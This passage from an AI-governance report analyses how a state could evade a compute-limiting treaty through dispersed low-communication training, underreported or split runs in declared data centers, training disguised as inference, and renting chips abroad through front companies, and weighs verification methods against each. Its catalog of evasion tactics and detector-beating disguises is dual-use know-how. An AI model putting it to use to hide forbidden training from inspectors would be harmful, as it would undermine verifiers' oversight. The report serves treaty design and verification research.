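The map's gaps are also weak evidence that hidden sites exist. The map omits more than half of the world's AI compute, although hardly any of the owners are trying to hide it. A small research group that starts with the largest sites, most of them American, would leave such gaps even if no one were hiding anything. An intelligence agency has better satellites, as well as informants and intercepted communications, and outsiders don't know how much more it can find.

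### Training across many sites

A cheater could also spread the chips over many small sites instead of building a large one. Until recently, this would have made training impractical. In ordinary training, every chip works on part of a batch of data, and the chips combine their results before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over internet connections would take 5,000 years.

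Low-communication training lets separate groups of chips exchange updates only rarely. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and it works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how much its parameters have changed since the round began.
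4. The sites exchange these changes, often in compressed form, and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and each site begins the next round from the result.

The method works because each site makes useful progress on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the exchanges only have to correct drift between the sites.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can handle. Models trained with this method performed as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that the method used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training, and that when one site failed, the others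 carried on.

A larger demonstration, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). About 20 participants trained it over the internet, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a later run at the scale of 100 billion parameters and notes that every participant in the earlier runs had to hold the whole model in memory. That requirement limits sites with a handful of chips but hardly affects sites with thousands.

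These runs are still far smaller than the one in the example. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × 7.2×10¹⁰ × 1.1×10¹² ≈ 4.8×10²³ FLOP

This training run used about half the compute limit in the MIRI draft and 1/210 of 10²⁶ FLOP. Import AI compares the resulting model to a good one from 2023 or 2024. But the run already had about 20 participants, as many as a cheater would need. A cheater would still have to replace the eight chips at each location with several thousand, and developers already know how to run thousands of chips together in one building.

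The method wastes some computing power. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were idle about 5.5% of the time. The model may also learn less from each operation when more sites take part, because their separate changes can interfere with each other. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) proposes a method to reduce this interference, which scaled better than DiLoCo with the number of workers in a test on a small model. No one has published a measurement of this loss for 20 sites with thousands of chips each.

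Some of the work needs even less communication. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that developers can more easily spread out the generation of artificial training data and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. A cheater could give those jobs to the small sites and keep the rest in one place.

### What dispersal costs the cheater

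Dispersal makes each site harder to notice but gives the verifier more sites to find. Suppose a single large site has a 50% chance of discovery in a year. If the cheater splits it into n sites, and the verifier finds each one independently with probability p, the overall risk stays the same when

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

The table shows this break-even value for 100,000 H100e of recent Nvidia hardware, with 30% added for cooling and losses. The 50% figure is only an illustration.

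| Number of sites | H100e per site | Power per site | Break-even chance of discovery per site per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 110 MW | 50% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 11 MW | 6.7% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 5.5 MW | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.1 MW | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 MW | 0.07% |

Splitting a large data center into 20 sites helps the cheater only if each site is about 15 times less likely to be found than the large one. That is plausible for detection by satellite, since a site of around 5 MW no longer needs the cooling towers that would reveal it. Splitting the chips further brings less benefit. A 1.1 MW site already looks like an ordinary commercial building, so going from 100 sites to 1,000 makes each one hardly any harder to spot by satellite but requires ten times as many premises.

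Informants are the greater danger to a dispersed project. Every site needs guards and technicians, and the building's owner may have to know something too. If one large site needs 100 people and 20 small ones need 200 in total, and each person has a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak within a year is 63% for the large site and 87% for the small ones combined. These staff numbers are guesses, and a disciplined military organization could have a much lower leak rate.

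The sites also share suppliers, managers and network links, so investigators who find one could trace others. The network links themselves would attract little attention, though. A 5-gigabit-per-second connection could send a full update for a trillion-parameter model in just under an hour, even without compression, and many businesses move that much data.

If a state spread a training run across 20 small sites of equal size and inspectors closed one, the other 19 could continue with 95% of the computing power. To stop the run, the verifier would have to act quickly on the whole network, which requires evidence about sites it hasn't yet found.

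### Can large sites be hidden?

Many writers on AI governance assume that large training sites are easy to see. Cankaya argued in *Are you secretly training AI?* (2024) that a developer might mask any one signature, but that several together would make a large operation detectable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also describes centralized sites as easily detectable, though it warns that developers may soon be able to train large models without them.

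Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on a search for sites. They assume that a state could hide 20 groups of 5,000 chips, each group drawing about 6 MW, partly by disguising their cooling. Even if dispersing the chips raised the cost by 30%, a figure they use only as an illustration, a government could easily afford it. Their case also gets stronger as hardware improves, because the same computing power needs less electricity. At Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent (H100e), the servers for 5,000 H100e need about 4.3 MW.

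The training demonstrations of 2026 support the technical part of Scher and Thiergart's argument, which was mostly a forecast when they made it in 2024. Their claim that a state could hide each group is still a judgment, because nobody has published a test in which one team hides a cluster and another tries to find it. They also say little about the extra people that 20 sites would need.

Much of the disagreement arises because people are considering sites of different sizes. A site with a million H100e would almost certainly attract attention, because so few buildings use a gigawatt of power. Satellites would probably record the construction of a site with 100,000, but analysts might mistake it for a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The verifier would need the right to inspect suspicious buildings at short notice, including military ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a site with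 100,000 H100e difficult to conceal but do not rule it out.

Satellite searches offer little protection against hidden groups of 5,000 chips, so the verifier would have to depend mainly on chip sales records and informants.

### The catalog entry

This entry compares two ways to house 100,000 H100e of recent Nvidia hardware. The entry on uncounted chips covers the cost of the chips themselves.

| Field | One site | 20 sites of 5,000 H100e |
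|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | The MIRI draft's ban on undeclared clusters above 16 H100e | The same rule; chips that work together over a network also count as one cluster |
| Type of cheater | A state that controls a military site or a large industrial plant | A state with many suitable buildings and a disciplined organization |
| Steps | Prepare a site under cover; connect power and cooling; install the chips; train | Convert existing buildings; install the chips; link the sites; train with infrequent exchanges |
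| Needs | 100 to 120 MW in one place; resident technicians | About 5.5 MW per site; ordinary network links; technicians for every site |
| Cost | About $1 billion for the building and utilities, at Epoch AI's rate of $12 billion per gigawatt; no estimate for the extra cost of secrecy | No estimate; 30% more than one site as an illustration |
| Traces | Construction; substation; cooling equipment; heat; orders for network switches; staff | Smaller versions of the same traces at each site; shared suppliers; traffic between sites; more people who know |
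| Detectability | No published probability. Satellites would probably record a new building within its two years of construction, but might not identify it | No published probability. Low for satellites; uncertain for informants, and likely to rise with each added site |
| Payoff | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days | The same run in about 31 days if idle time is the only loss, or 38 days if it needs 30% more computing |
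| Confidence | High for power and heat; low for detectability, since the evidence comes from sites that nobody hid | Moderate that the training would work; very low for detectability and staff numbers |

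## Could a forbidden training run be hidden in a declared data center?

A state that cheats with declared chips only has to hide what it runs on them. The verifier already knows where the chips are and expects them to be busy, so the state doesn't have to conceal a stockpile or power a secret building.

A state can underreport a run, for example by declaring 8×10²³ FLOP for a run that used 10²⁶. It can also split the run into jobs that each stay below a limit, a practice known as compute structuring, or present training as permitted inference. Only underreporting leaves chip time that the operator can't explain. When a run is split, the operator declares every job and conceals only that the jobs belong together. When training is presented as inference, the records account for all the chip time but describe the wrong kind of work.

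### Snapshots and random chip checks

Much of the later work builds on a proposal by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from 2022. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory. It stores a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce.
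2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer supplies the transcript that matches each hash. On a computer that both sides trust, inspectors rerun a few short segments and compare the results.

If a developer underreported a run, snapshots from the missing part would match nothing in the transcript.

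Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula reduces to

checks per year = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − 0.95 × s)

where p is the desired chance of detection and s is the share of the site's chips that the run occupies. The 0.95 is the chance that a chip in the run took at least one snapshot in the past 30 days. At a site with 500,000 H100e, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at full theoretical speed would occupy about 3,200 chips for a year, or 0.64%. A 90% chance of detection would take about 380 checks a year, a light load for inspectors who are already at the site.

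A run of 2×10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the MIRI draft, would take about 38,000 checks to detect, because it occupies far fewer chips than a larger run and only snapshots taken after it passed the limit prove a violation. Even a successful check might happen as late as a month after the run ended.

Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system would need about 232 inspectors to detect runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

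The system doesn't exist yet. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. Nobody has a proven way to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one, and researchers have fooled early tests. Some chips also do work such as climate modeling, which produces no AI model to copy, so the operator would have to exempt them or prove their use in another way.

A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce. That works for models trained from scratch but not for post-training, which always starts from an existing model. For post-training, a verifier would need to record the sequence of earlier models each model was built from and add up the compute used at every stage.

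### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is an audit of chip time. The verifier works out how many chip-hours a site had and subtracts the uses it has verified:

unexplained remainder = chip-hours available − chip-hours of verified use

The operator passes if, as Scher and Thiergart put it, there are not enough chip-hours left for a violation.

A site with 500,000 H100e has 4.38 billion H100e-hours a year (500,000 × 8,760). If the operator can account for 98% of them, the other 2% is 87.6 million H100e-hours, the equivalent of 10,000 chips running all year. At 40% utilization, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 292 days, so a site could pass an audit with a 2% tolerance and still have far exceeded the limit in the MIRI draft. To rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the verifier would have to reduce the unaccounted-for compute to 0.016% of the total, the equivalent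 of 80 chips.

The accounting period also matters. All 500,000 chips together could finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 5.8 days, which would leave only 1.6% of the chip-hours unexplained in an annual account but more than 80% in a weekly one. Frequent accounts therefore help expose short runs on many chips, but they don't help detect a run that uses 10,000 chips all year.

Counting the available hours is fairly easy, since a power meter shows when a server is on. Deciding how many hours the declared work should have taken is harder. Baker and colleagues describe three methods. The simplest is to assume that the operator worked about as efficiently as possible and divide the declared operations by the speed of the chips at that efficiency. Suppose the verifier assumes 45% utilization and an honest operator achieved 40%. Then 11% of the hours appear unexplained, the equivalent of about 56,000 chips. If the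 verifier assumed 40% and the operator achieved 45%, the same number of chips could do other work without leaving any hours unexplained. Weather also affects efficiency. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

Another method estimates the number of operations from electricity use. Every operation takes energy, so a site's total energy limits its total work. But the energy per operation varies with the chip's settings and the kind of arithmetic, and an outside meter records only the total. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot exclude is roughly

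(uncertainty in the energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter's readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because chips run faster at lower precision. It is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to mislead the meter hid at least 0.41 times that maximum.

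With the most restrictions added, including having the verifier rerun the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. At the example site, that is still 29,500 H100e, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days at full theoretical speed. Power measurements are useful for catching gross misreporting but can't lower the bound to 2%.

The remaining method compares physical traces of the work, such as its pattern of power use, with what the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chip to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error, but an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can tolerate little.

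### Splitting a run into smaller jobs

Accounting does not catch compute structuring, because every job is on the books. The verifier has to recognize that separate jobs produced one model. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider whether cloud companies could do this. They make five assumptions:

- fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs;
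- these hosts can record each job's chips, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code;
- they check who their customers are;
- they share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator;
- developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

The host compares each job with thresholds for total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. The host then adds up the customer's suspicious jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran together and exchanged a lot of data. A total or combined speed that is too high triggers an inspection.

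Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs above 10²⁴ FLOP when the legal limit is 10²⁶. The MIRI draft's limit is 10²⁴, so the same ratio would mean examining jobs above 10²², which is also the draft's reporting threshold.

They work through three ways a customer might try to avoid the rules:

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs run one after another | Detected | Splitting a run doesn't change its total compute or average speed |
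| Jobs run at the same time and share updates | Detected, unless the jobs can train almost independently | The updates produce large, regular data transfers |
| Training made to look like other work | Detected | False activity adds to a job's compute and traffic but can't reduce what training needs |

Seferis and Fist argued for these results but did not test them on real workloads. The exception for nearly independent jobs has also become more important. The low-communication training demonstrations they cite used four servers with eight chips each, a fifth as many as the Covenant-72B run. Covenant-72B's developers compressed the updates 146-fold, so each participant sent only about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes. A traffic threshold low enough to detect that would probably also flag many ordinary customers.

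The thresholds would also flag any large inference service. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed run. This would be reasonable with a handful of large customers, but the host would still need a way to tell training from inference among the jobs it flagged.

The assumption that the host keeps honest records is the least plausible one when the cheater is a state. Shavit's chip checks depend less on the operator's word. To catch a shared run to which several companies each contributed a few chips, inspectors could treat the world's chips as one pool. If that pool held ten million chips, about 6,000 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP.

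### Telling training from inference

Training and inference usually leave different physical traces. In training, the chips calculate a prediction and then work backward through the model to adjust its parameters. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. In a large cluster, the chips also pause to exchange updates, often about once a second.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise workloads and improving the classifier. It was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest disguised workloads it had not seen before.

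Even the ordinary error rate is a problem at a large site. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of work that wasn't training. If 10,000 of the 500,000 chips were training and inspectors classified each chip once, they would correctly flag about 9,900 chips and wrongly flag about 15,000. The readings also come from the chips, so an owner could falsify them unless the hardware prevented it.

A meter on the building's power supply avoids that weakness. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm of training even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs only two readings a second.

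They then tried eight disguises, and only one often worked. In its strongest form, it hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught 87% of runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, a 29-day run would take 56 days. Gargiulo and Kulp, whose measurements Kimpson and colleagues cite, tested four other disguises on a real chip and found that they reduced throughput by 28% to 69%.

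This is the most encouraging evidence for the verifier, although it comes from a model of a data center, not a real one. Some permitted work has a similar rhythm and would set off false alarms. The method also checks only for training in which all the chips work in sync.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Making the attempts is inference, and the chips do the same calculations as when the model answers a customer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while learning from one takes about six. If the model generates ten tokens for each one it learns from (an illustrative ratio), generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%. An inspector who looked at a random moment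 would usually find the chips doing inference.

An agreement therefore has to state whether generation counts toward a run's total. If the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP covered only the learning steps, a developer with this ratio could use 4.3×10²³ FLOP in total. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to prevent forgery of Shavit's transcripts. One way to prevent it is to make developers commit to their training data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the data during the run.

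*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that even a perfect test for training would miss the gains in capability that now come from inference alone. Models increasingly perform better when they compute for longer before answering.

### Inference-only data centers

Several proposals from 2026 would modify data centers so that they can serve a model but can't usefully train one. *Plan A*, a wider policy proposal, includes building the capacity for such retrofits. It reports that some of the work is in progress and more is needed. Four checks are under discussion.

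**Bandwidth limits** rely on text taking up far less data than updates to a model. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. At 10 megabytes per second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to send. This mainly prevents training, though a monitor on the cable would also reveal unusual traffic. The limit needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Text services would hardly slow down, but video would need a higher limit.

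The unsolved problem is low-communication training. With the same compression as Covenant-72B, the trillion-parameter update shrinks to 27 gigabytes and takes 46 minutes to send. If the chips computed for five minutes between updates, training would take about ten times as long, so a six-day run at the example site would take two months. This is a rough extrapolation, because nobody has tested such training across the thousands of separate groups a site this large would contain.

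**Memory wipes** would erase the progress of a hidden training run. The operator would regularly overwrite all the memory in a rack, prove that it had done so, and reload only approved models. A failed proof would reveal that the operator had kept some data. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours, which is far too long to do daily. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might reduce this to 43 minutes, or 3% of the day. The method also could not reach more than 100 terabytes of the storage in the test. That is enough space for the parameters and training records of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, which would take up 10 to 20 terabytes.

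**Recomputing sampled work** checks whether outputs came from the declared model. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out, and the verifier reruns a random sample. If 2% of outputs came from something else, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method requires reruns to give exactly the same answer, which Baker and colleagues consider feasible. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that its software runs about 5% slower when results are made repeatable.

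Deciding where to do the recomputing is harder. A machine that the verifier controls could leak trade secrets and customers' messages, while one that the operator controls could give false results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by MIRI, would put the machine in a room with no outside connections. Recomputing also covers only work whose results leave the chips. Chips that are reported as idle but secretly in use produce no outputs to sample, so the verifier still needs compute accounting.

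**Zero-knowledge proofs** would remove the need to share secrets, because they prove mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules and reveal nothing else about it. They would detect the same false outputs as recomputing, but they take a huge amount of computation. In small experiments in 2026, proving that a model had produced a given token took more than a million times as long as producing the token.

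Proving only a sample of tokens makes that computing requirement less prohibitive than it sounds. An operator that spent 0.1% of its compute on proofs could prove about one token in a billion. It could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before the verifier sampled one. If each false token concealed 30 kilobytes of data, the total would be 30 terabytes. Researchers disagree about whether each proof must also cover all the text before the token, which could require thousands of times more compute. The MIRI design treats these proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

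Bandwidth limits and memory wipes look like the best pair to develop first. Neither requires the operator to share secrets, and each addresses a weakness of the other. Slow connections make it hard for a group of chips to combine its training progress with that of other groups, and wipes erase the progress a group makes on its own. Harack and colleagues' estimate that states could verify rules for data centers within a few years also depends on building and installing special hardware.

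None of the four checks would detect a site that honestly generated attempts for a reinforcement learning run at another location. A list of approved models would help, because the developer needs attempts from the latest version of its model, and the site would be allowed to load only versions the verifier had already accepted.

### The catalog entry

The example is a state that trains a model on declared chips at a site with 500,000 H100e.

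| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | The MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and its duty to report runs above 10²²; at an inference-only site, the ban on training |
| Type of cheater | A state that controls the data center; a cloud customer would also have to deceive the host |
| Steps | Train on declared chips; report the run as smaller, as separate jobs or as inference; keep the records consistent |
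| Needs | A large, busy site and staff who will falsify records; no extra chips, buildings or power |
| Cost | No estimate of the total; 28% to 69% less throughput for four disguises tested on a real chip, and 93% more compute for the one that worked best against a building's power meter |
| Traces | Unexplained chip-hours; snapshots that match no transcript; the rhythm of training in power use; regular data transfers; informants |
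| Detectability | Random chip checks: 90% within a month of the run's end, for about 380 checks a year, if secure snapshots existed. Power meter: at least 87% within a day for synchronized training, in simulation. Reinforcement learning spread over several sites: no estimate |
| Payoff | About 1.25×10²⁶ FLOP a year from a 2% remainder, or 125 times the limit |
| Confidence | High for the accounting arithmetic; moderate that disguising training is costly; low for detection rates at a real site, because nobody has tested these methods on one whose operator was trying to cheat |

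## Could a cheater rent computing power abroad?

A state can also run a forbidden job on chips it rents in another country. No chips cross its border, and it doesn't need a secret building or power supply. The data center may even be on the verifier's register, so the state has to hide only that it is the customer.

If a state rents computing power abroad, most of the evidence is in the host country, where the provider has the contract, payment records, login records and network logs. The cheater can't falsify these as easily as it could at home. But the verifier can't get them without the host's help, and the customer named in the contract may be a company the verifier has never heard of.

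Renting also makes the cheater dependent on the host, which could copy the model or cut off access during the run. Cutting off access after the run achieves little, because the cheater can download a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, in about two hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

### Ways to rent

The simplest arrangement is a contract with a cloud company that owns the chips and operates the data center. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each B200 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the 15,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 78 days.

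A provider can also build a data center for a single customer. The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is one such project in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A customer with a whole site to itself may run its own software there, and the provider then learns little about individual jobs.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a US license since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. But until November 2026, the same company could rent identical chips without a license.

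Subsidiaries and intermediaries make the real customer harder to identify. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, count seven Megaspeed subsidiaries in five overseas markets. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records, reviewed by Reuters, of about $13.3 billion in deals involving Megaspeed. The records often mention Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, which had agreements for computing capacity through 2028. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries also had cloud agreements with each other worth about $300 million. If an order passed through all of these companies, the building's owner would see only a Malaysian customer and would have to trace three more links to reach Alibaba.

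The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

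Renting is much cheaper than buying for a single run. The Business Times puts the price of renting an Nvidia B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100e-hours at 40% utilization. If a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, the run would cost about $200 million, compared with $1.8 billion to buy 100,000 H100e. But a cheater might not find tens of thousands of chips available for a single month. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

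### How much foreign compute do Chinese companies use?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than its estimate for any other source of Chinese compute, including domestic production. The simulation assigns ranges to known projects in Southeast Asia and to capacity in American, European and other Asian data centers. It then multiplies the result by an assumed factor, as in the smuggling estimates, to allow for undiscovered deals.

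In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025. Cloud providers and a residual group of buyers account for about 16 million of these. Subtracting the compute set aside for leading American developers leaves 11 million, and examining the residual group more closely reduces this to about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from press reports of deals. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound if those reports are accurate.

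The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers and got no figures. It has the least information about neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. A separate ChinaTalk analysis estimated China's total compute from demand and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The match supports the total but not the division between chips in China and chips abroad.

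The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. That objection is unconvincing for a single large site, where the chips communicate mainly with each other and the customer only sends instructions. Delay matters more when a customer combines many distant sites.

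A cheater who rented 100,000 H100-equivalents abroad would be using only about a tenth of what Chinese companies probably already use there, so ordinary business would provide good cover.

### What could providers check?

Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government extend these rules to compute providers. Providers would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute. They would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

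Some US export licenses already include similar conditions. A January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule requires applicants to show that the company receiving the chips will screen its remote users. Applicants must also list remote users who are in China, Russia and several other countries or whose parent companies are based there.

These checks catch a customer that signs up under its own name or through a subsidiary with published ownership. They work less well against a front company with a local owner and a plausible business. A customer can also split its work among several providers and stay below the amount that triggers a check at each one.

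A second proposal is for providers to report large workloads, whoever the customer is. A cheater could not avoid a report by using a false name, but could do so by splitting the run into smaller jobs. If providers reported every job above 10²⁴ FLOP, a customer could divide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into just over 100 jobs. With a threshold of 10²² FLOP, the customer would need more than 10,000. But providers would then have to report anyone who used 1,000 H100e for about seven hours, and most of those customers would be doing permitted work.

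If providers also shared their records, a regulator could add up one customer's jobs across all of them. This would fail if the customer used an unrelated front company at each provider, unless the records showed who paid or who ultimately owned each company. The regulator could also check network logs for the regular data exchanges of low-communication training. Matching transfers at two providers every 20 minutes, for example, would be a reason to investigate, though the customer could disguise them by sending the data through other servers.

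Record sharing is most practical with the handful of large hosts that Seferis and Fist have in mind, but many more companies could host part of a training run. If even one neocloud stayed outside the system, the total would omit any computing done there.

### The US rule of November 2026

Much of the remote use described above was legal, so it is not evidence of cheating. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of some earlier projects.

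The rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data center serves companies whose parent is based in one of those places.

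The license requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* had pointed out that the bureau could not restrict a foreign provider's services if no Americans were involved in the sale. The new rule partly solves this problem because it regulates the use of the chips, so it can cover a foreign provider that has no American staff.

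"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

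The threshold is still too high to enforce the MIRI draft. At 40% utilization, a data center with 757 H100e could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it more than ten years, but a customer using 11 such data centers could finish in one year. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across linked data centers, which share resources and work as a unified whole. However, separate providers might not know that a customer had linked their sites. Using more providers raises the chance of discovery, but a front company that deceived one might well deceive the others.

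A customer could also exploit the exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that online stores use to suggest products, by describing forbidden training as work on one. The provider would have to examine the workload to find out. A treaty verifier would have this difficulty with every customer, because a treaty would restrict what people compute, whereas the US rule mainly restricts who can be a customer.

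The early effects suggest that rented compute matters a great deal to some developers. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. If that time depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. The rule could also push the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese company, into 2027, though American companies' safeguards against distillation account for part of that delay.

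It is too early to say how well the rule works, because data centers that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Rental prices for the B300 fell about 7% between the end of October and late November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centers were trying to sell their capacity to American customers. These data centers evidently expect to lose business, but some Chinese customers may return through intermediaries.

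### Hosts that don't ask

Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, a cheater who rented chips in a member state would still face inspections, and the host government would have a duty to prevent violations. Neither safeguard applies in a country outside the agreement. Satellites could show the verifier that a data center exists there, but not who uses it.

The draft's ban on selling chips to such a country would gradually reduce its capacity, but the country could keep renting out its existing chips for several years. A less drastic option is to keep supplying chips if the host opens its customer records to the verifier. That would work only if every major chipmaking country took part.

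A host country that has joined the agreement may also prefer not to know who its customers are, because questioning every large one could drive business to a neighbor that doesn't. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's rental market.

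In the US rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. Within a week of the rule taking effect, Malaysia was advising data center operators not to serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Pressure can produce a quick response against named companies, but a new front company wouldn't be on the list.

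Penalties deter large providers more than small ones. Suppose a provider would make $20 million in profit from a forbidden run and would forfeit it if caught. If a large provider would also lose $1 billion in future business, a 2% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. A small company with only $10 million to lose would take the job unless the chance exceeded 67%. A treaty would therefore need either to make small providers post a large deposit or to hold their governments responsible.

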